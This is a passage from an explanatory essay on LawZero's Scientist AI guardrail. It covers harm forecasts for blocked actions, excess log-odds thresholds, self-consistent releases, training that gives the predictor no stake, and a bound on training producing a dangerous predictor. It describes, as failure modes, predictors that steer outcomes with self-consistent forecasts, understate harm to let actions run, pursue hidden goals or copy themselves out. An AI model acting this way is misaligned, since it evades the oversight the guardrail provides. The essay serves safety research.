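*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that two causal models can be essentially the same and still give different verdicts on agency, depending on whether the modeller has drawn the rules governing each variable as separate variables. It also proposes measuring agency by degree rather than classifying systems as agents or non-agents. Many real oracles would fall in between. For example, a developer might refit her oracle every week but replace it whenever a rival had scored better over the past year. The refitting would pull its answers towards 0.5, while the replacement rule would favour extreme answers, and a yes-or-no test can't show which has the greater effect.

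## A guardrail that forecasts the harm of actions it can block

Investors can ignore an oracle's answer, but the code around a guardrail acts on every forecast it gets. The developer wrote that code, so she knows in advance how it will respond to each possible forecast.

The guardrail from the first section is part of a design called Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed this design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a safer alternative to AI agents. LawZero, a nonprofit Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing Scientist AI.

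Suppose an AI agent that works for a hospital proposes to merge duplicate patient records. If the merge runs, there is a 0.30 chance that it will destroy records the doctors need. If the guardrail blocks it, a clerk does the work by hand, and the chance of losing needed records is 0.01. The guardrail blocks any action whose forecast chance of harm is 0.10 or more.

### Three questions about one action

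The developer could have the predictor forecast how likely the harm is overall. If it answers below 0.10, the merge runs and the true chance of harm is 0.30. If it answers 0.10 or more, the guardrail blocks the merge and the true chance is 0.01. So no answer is self-consistent, just as no forecast of a jam on the bridge was.

She should ask how likely the harm is if the merge runs, P(harm | do(run)). The answer is 0.30 whatever the guardrail does with it, because the question assumes that the merge runs. Since 0.30 is above the threshold, the guardrail blocks the merge.

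The other two questions now have answers as well. Will the guardrail allow the merge? No. How likely is the harm overall?

P(harm) = P(allowed) × 0.30 + P(blocked) × 0.01 = 0 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.01

The overall forecast is correct and harmless as long as the verdict doesn't depend on it. If the verdict did, the guardrail would allow the merge because it had predicted that the merge would be blocked.

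A predictor can make the same mistake by learning from the wrong records. If the guardrail has blocked such merges for a year, about one proposal in a hundred in the hospital's logs led to harm. A predictor fitted to those logs would rate the next proposal as safe, much as the pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk. To estimate the 0.30, it needs evidence about merges that ran.

### Measuring harm against doing nothing

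A fixed threshold also doesn't account for the harm that blocking an action could cause. Suppose the agent proposes to restart a failing heart monitor, and the chance of harm is 0.15 if it does and 0.40 if it doesn't. A guardrail with a threshold below 0.15 would block the restart, even though restarting is safer.

Bengio and colleagues therefore compare the two outcomes. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds. Their guardrail looks at how far an action raises the log-odds of harm above what they would be if the system abstained. For the merge, this excess is

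logit(0.30) − logit(0.01) = −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75

Running the merge multiplies the odds of harm by about 42. The guardrail blocks an action when the excess reaches a threshold, α. With a baseline of 0.01, the old threshold of 0.10 corresponds to an α of about 2.4.

This measure gives more weight to increases in the chance of rare harms than of likely ones. An action that raises the chance of harm from 0.0001 to 0.001 has an excess of 2.3. One that raises it from 0.5 to 0.6 has an excess of only 0.41, although it adds about a hundred times as much probability. Bengio and colleagues assume that abstaining is the cautious option and say settings where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis. The failing monitor is one of those settings.

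In most of LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the action is the release of a prediction. In one example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would. Before releasing that figure, the scaffold has the predictor estimate the chance of serious harm if the user sees it and if the user doesn't. Releasing it has a 30 per cent chance of causing harm, so the user gets a symbol meaning "no prediction" instead.

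### Forecasting its own later verdicts

Some actions are harmful only because of what they make possible. Suppose the hospital's agent first obtains permission to edit the records and then merges them. For simplicity, assume that a merge now does harm with probability 0.5 if the guardrail allows it, and that nothing else can go wrong.

The permission does no harm by itself, so its risk depends on what the guardrail will decide about the merge. A correct estimate would lead it to block the merge, but its estimate may be too low on the day, or a technician may have switched it off. If the merge gets through 5 per cent of the time,

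P(harm | do(grant permission)) = 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

This is below 0.10, so the guardrail grants the permission. It would refuse if the merge got through at least 20 per cent of the time.

The predictor therefore has to forecast the guardrail's own later verdict. Levi would also let a person forecast her own later choices, since his thesis covers only the choice she is making now. The guardrail never needs a forecast of its present verdict, because the intervention replaces that forecast.

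Bengio and colleagues build this into their definition of excess harm, which sets one release by intervention and leaves the guardrail's rule in force for all the others. A developer could instead have the predictor assume that every later step will run. The permission would then have a forecast of 0.5, and the guardrail would refuse it. That is safer, but the guardrail would also refuse many harmless requests, because most permissions could lead to harm if nobody checked what came next.

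The drawback of counting on later checks is that the guardrail is more lenient now when it predicts stricter checks later. For a plan with a known end, the predictor can work backwards from the last step. A system that runs indefinitely has no last step, so the predictor has to estimate future verdicts from past ones, and those estimates will be wrong if the hospital changes its rules.

Small risks also add up. If the agent requested forty such permissions with independent risks of 0.025, the guardrail would grant every one, and the chance of at least one harm would be 64 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the excess harm from everything the system releases. They acknowledge that applying α to each release may not keep the total within this limit. They suggest dividing the total among a fixed number of releases, or keeping a running budget, but leave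 the details to future work.

### Separating a forecast from its release

An ordinary language model learns to write what people write, and people often write to get something. Scientist AI's training data would distinguish facts from claims. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems would appear as facts, and almost everything else would appear as a record that someone said something. For example, the data might correctly record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, even though that claim is false.

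To explain why someone made a claim, the predictor has to account for whether the claim is true, so it learns to estimate the truth of claims that the data never confirm or refute. Users then phrase their questions in the form reserved for facts, and the answer should estimate what is true rather than what somebody would say.

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by updating a broad prior on a fixed body of data. The posterior contains no goal, and the prior and the data determine one correct answer to each question, regardless of what anyone prefers.

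Releasing an answer is a separate event with its own variable. The predictor learns to answer questions that contain do(released = *q*), meaning that the scaffold has released the figure *q*. Adding this to a question may change the predictor's probabilities only for later events. If the scaffold releases a high forecast of a bank run, the predictor should assign a higher probability to heavy withdrawals tomorrow. It shouldn't raise its probability that the bank lost money last year, although a depositor who reads the forecast might reasonably conclude that it did. The sequence model that opened boxes at random needed the same rule for its own actions.

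Bengio and colleagues also want each released forecast to be self-consistent, which they write as a condition:

q = Q(y | x, do(released = q))

Here Q is the predictor, *y* is the event and *x* is the background information. The forecast only has to be self-consistent by the predictor's own estimates. The predictor estimates what would follow from each possible release without looking for a solution, and the scaffold chooses among the results.

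The scaffold finds two solutions for the bank, 0.05 and 0.95. It has to choose between them by a rule that people have written down and can inspect, such as taking the forecast with the lower predicted harm, 0.05. The traffic bridge has no solution, so the scaffold may release the figure with the smallest error. That figure would be about 0.5, with an error of 0.3.

The predictor's target does not depend on solving this equation, because the data are fixed before the scaffold releases anything. Counterfactual oracles also keep the forecast separate from its effects, but they forecast only what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

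*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account of the design by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the training questions as asking for the probability of an event "if you were to output q". It describes ensuring that the answers are accurate as an open problem. Nobody sees what an unreleased forecast would have done, just as the medical adviser's grader could not see what the treatment the doctor rejected would have done. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which predictions influence outcomes, and adding the results to the data. We don't yet know how well lessons from these situations would carry over to a bank run.

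The predictor also keeps no memory between queries, so its answer about the merge can't depend on a private note that it allowed the permission. This rules out schemes that need such notes, but a predictor could still always understate the harm of merging records, since a fixed habit like that needs no memory. The scaffold may also include the history of earlier releases in the query.

### Training that gives the predictor no stake

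LawZero compares a predictor rewarded for accuracy to a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that the team will lose, and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. Under consequence-invariant training, the predictor's score depends only on how well it explains data that already exist, so it cannot raise its score by influencing later events.

Besides restricting rewards, the requirement bars developers from selecting saved versions of the predictor by their errors after release, as the first oracle developer did. Developers must also exclude consequences that the system only anticipates. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) warned that a predictor trained to reduce its expected future errors could have an incentive to influence engineers to give it more computing power.

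Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. Some future outcomes are interchangeable under the prior, such as heads and tails on coins that nobody has tossed. If swapping these outcomes turns one predictor into another, training must treat the two predictors alike, so it can't favour one because of the future that predictor would bring about.

In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line each turn. If the released probability of a step to the right is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is self-consistent, so a predictor could steer the marker without giving a wrong probability. It could bring the marker to +5 by releasing 3/4 whenever the marker was to the left of +5 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right.

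A predictor that aims for +5 pushes the marker right at both +3 and −3. A predictor that is unaffected by swapping left and right can't do this, because if it pushes right at +3, it must push equally hard to the left at −3. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, the condition doesn't exclude a predictor that steers the marker towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 where it is. They also expect predictors to break the symmetry by accident during learning, so they impose it only on the training process. They concede that this requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

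Successive training runs are harder to control. Results from earlier releases may enter the next predictor's training data as ordinary records. The data for each run are fixed, but over many runs the predictions help shape them, as the pollster's did. Customers also influence which predictors survive. If hospitals buy whichever guardrail blocks the least, predictors that understate harm will spread even if no developer ever rewarded one. Bengio and colleagues say that the results of deployment must not shape the selection of future predictors, but a developer can't easily impose that rule on its customers.

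### The safety bound

An honest target doesn't guarantee an honest predictor, because training starts with a random network and never quite reaches the target. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor along the way. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a particular harmful event by more than A_safe, compared with releasing nothing. The designers describe the event in ordinary language, for example that the system has copied itself to an outside server.

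Their theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define the two terms, the paper sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands by loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior.

- R_shell describes predictors before training. Some fraction of the random networks in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest such fraction in any band.
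- C_bad describes what training does. It is a limit on how many times training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band.

At every stage of training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall fraction is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed that bound either. If one network in a billion were dangerous in the worst band, and training could multiply that fraction by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

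The theorem does not give the size of either term. Bengio's argument that R_shell is small starts from the game of Go. If only one move in a hundred is good, and a player needs a hundred good moves to win, a player who moves at random wins with probability 0.01 to the power of 100, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. He suggests measuring a system's agency by how unlikely an unaimed system would be to achieve the same result.

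Bengio and colleagues apply the idea to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that seriously harming 100 users would require the guardrail to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

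The rarity of dangerous predictors is, by itself, weak evidence that training won't find one. Winning Go strategies are just as rare among random strategies, yet programs trained to win find them. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and the plan depends on finding one. So the argument depends mostly on C_bad and on the claim that training without any reward for consequences would find the dangerous predictors only by accident.

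An appendix to the paper breaks this down further. Within one band, the dangerous fraction is at most

exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ)

K measures how much information the quantities that guide training, such as the size of the error's slope, happen to contain about where the dangerous predictors are. K₀ measures how strongly the random starting networks are already biased towards dangerous predictors. N is the number of error patterns that would cause the harm, and dΨ measures how rare each pattern is. If the first three terms added up to 60 and the last was 100, the fraction would be at most e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Bengio and colleagues expect dΨ to be by far the largest term, because *d* grows with the enormous number of questions a predictor can answer, but they have not measured any of the terms in a real system.

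### What the bound rests on

The chatbot figure is so small because it treats the 10,000 errors as independent. A network could make them all because of one misconception, such as that flattery never hurts anyone. If one predictor in a thousand within some band had that misconception, and it was enough to cause the harm, R_shell would be at least 0.001. The appendix notes that the estimate can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors commonly vary. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a misconception would conflict with other evidence and so raise the loss. They also require a minimum share of the training questions to be about harm, so that errors on those questions matter. This makes a shared misconception less likely, but the size of R_shell is still a conjecture.

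A guardrail can also fail when its predictor hasn't learned anything. Suppose an untrained predictor outputs 0.5 for every question. The predicted chance of harm is then 0.5 whether or not the merge runs. The excess log-odds is zero, which is below any positive α, so the guardrail allows the merge. With the same predictor, the simpler rule with a threshold of 0.10 would have blocked every action.

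In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialised network could do only by incredible luck, and asked what evil could come from such a network. Its own predictions could do very little harm, since a stream of 0.5s is no use to anyone. But when the network guards another AI, the harm comes from the other AI, and the guard can let it through just by failing to predict it. Nearly all the predictors in some high-loss band might then be dangerous, which would put R_shell close to 1 and make the theorem's limit useless. A developer could still rely on the appendix's separate limits for each band, by measuring a predictor's loss and refusing to use it if it falls in a band with too many dangerous predictors.

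The argument also assumes that a perfectly honest guardrail would be good enough. Bengio and colleagues define danger by the posterior's own forecasts, so a hazard that can't be inferred from the data won't count as dangerous. If no record contains evidence that merging files corrupts the allergy list, even an ideal predictor will miss this hazard. They add that someone could engineer the prior or the data so that even honest conditionalizing led to harm, and they assume that nobody has.

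Readers who doubt the claims about C_bad can rely on a simpler result in the appendix. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior makes an adequate guardrail, the predictor eventually will too. This result does not establish how dangerous the predictor might be before then.

### Objections and tests

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the safety argument, says the argument covers the risk of the predictor developing hidden goals, but not deliberate misuse, accidental one-off errors or larger agents built on top of the predictor. The paper also leaves open whether several such predictors would be safe together, and it only partly answers the worry that a network might contain information it never expresses in words.

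*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an independent critique, objects that a true answer can be dangerous. If a user asks how to cure cancer, the system might describe steps that include building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail is meant to catch such an answer by forecasting what would happen if the user read it, so the strength of the objection depends on how accurate that forecast is.

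The same critic argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting or making causal assumptions. This matters because the guardrail needs interventional forecasts. A commenter replies that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The predictor can also learn from other people's experiments, including randomised trials. That may be enough for familiar actions such as merging records, but the guardrail will have the least evidence about new kinds of action, where mistakes could be most serious.

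Other criticisms apply to guardrails in general. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that no filter can reliably block every harmful input to an AI more powerful than the filter, and that if the filter is as capable as the AI, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted AI. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that every program that predicts whether agents are safe always gets some agent wrong, much as the contrarian at breakfast could falsify any note. These results rule out a perfect guardrail, which Bengio doesn't promise, but they don't show how often a good one would fail in practice. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with other, partly independent checks.

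Experiments could settle more than these general arguments can. Bengio and colleagues report none but propose several. Researchers could check whether the predictor gives the same answer when they paraphrase or translate a question, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". They could also search for dangerous predictors within a loss band. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though finding none wouldn't prove it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an early version probably won't meet all the mathematical conditions, but that he still expects it to be useful as a guardrail.

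### Who blocks the merge?

If the predictor is honest, it supplies the forecasts 0.30 and 0.01 but does not decide what to do about them. Whoever set α at 2.4 determined that the guardrail would block the merge. With α at 4, the guardrail would have allowed the merge on the same forecasts.

If the predictor returned 0.02 for the merge because that number would let the merge run, the predictor would be making the choice. The hospital couldn't tell this from an ordinary forecasting error, so the argument is mainly about training, where developers can at least control what they reward.

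The scaffold, by contrast, openly selects outputs for their effects, as when it releases the 0.05 about the bank. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be agentic even if the predictor isn't, and they want the goals written in code that people can read. An auditor who reads "release the forecast with the lower predicted harm" knows the scaffold's goal but not which forecast it will release, because that depends on harm forecasts from a network she can't read in the same way.

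Turning such a system into a full agent takes little extra code. The scaffold could list a thousand possible actions, have the predictor estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal safely, and carry out the action with the highest estimate. The predictor would still answer the same kinds of questions. In the interview, Bengio described this kind of agent as the next stage of the research, and he hopes to extend the guarantees to it.

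People also have to decide what counts as harm. LawZero notes that the predictor can forecast whether an action would violate a moral principle without caring about the principle. Bengio thinks society should decide what counts as harm, preferably by democratic means. In practice, the hospital running the system will make many of the smaller decisions, some without noticing. The 0.01 in the example assumes that a clerk merges the records by hand after the guardrail blocks the merge. If the hospital dismissed the clerk, and the duplicates left in the files caused harm with probability 0.20, the excess log-odds of running the merge would fall from 3.75 to 0.54. The guardrail would then allow the merge, although the predictor, α and the merge had not changed.
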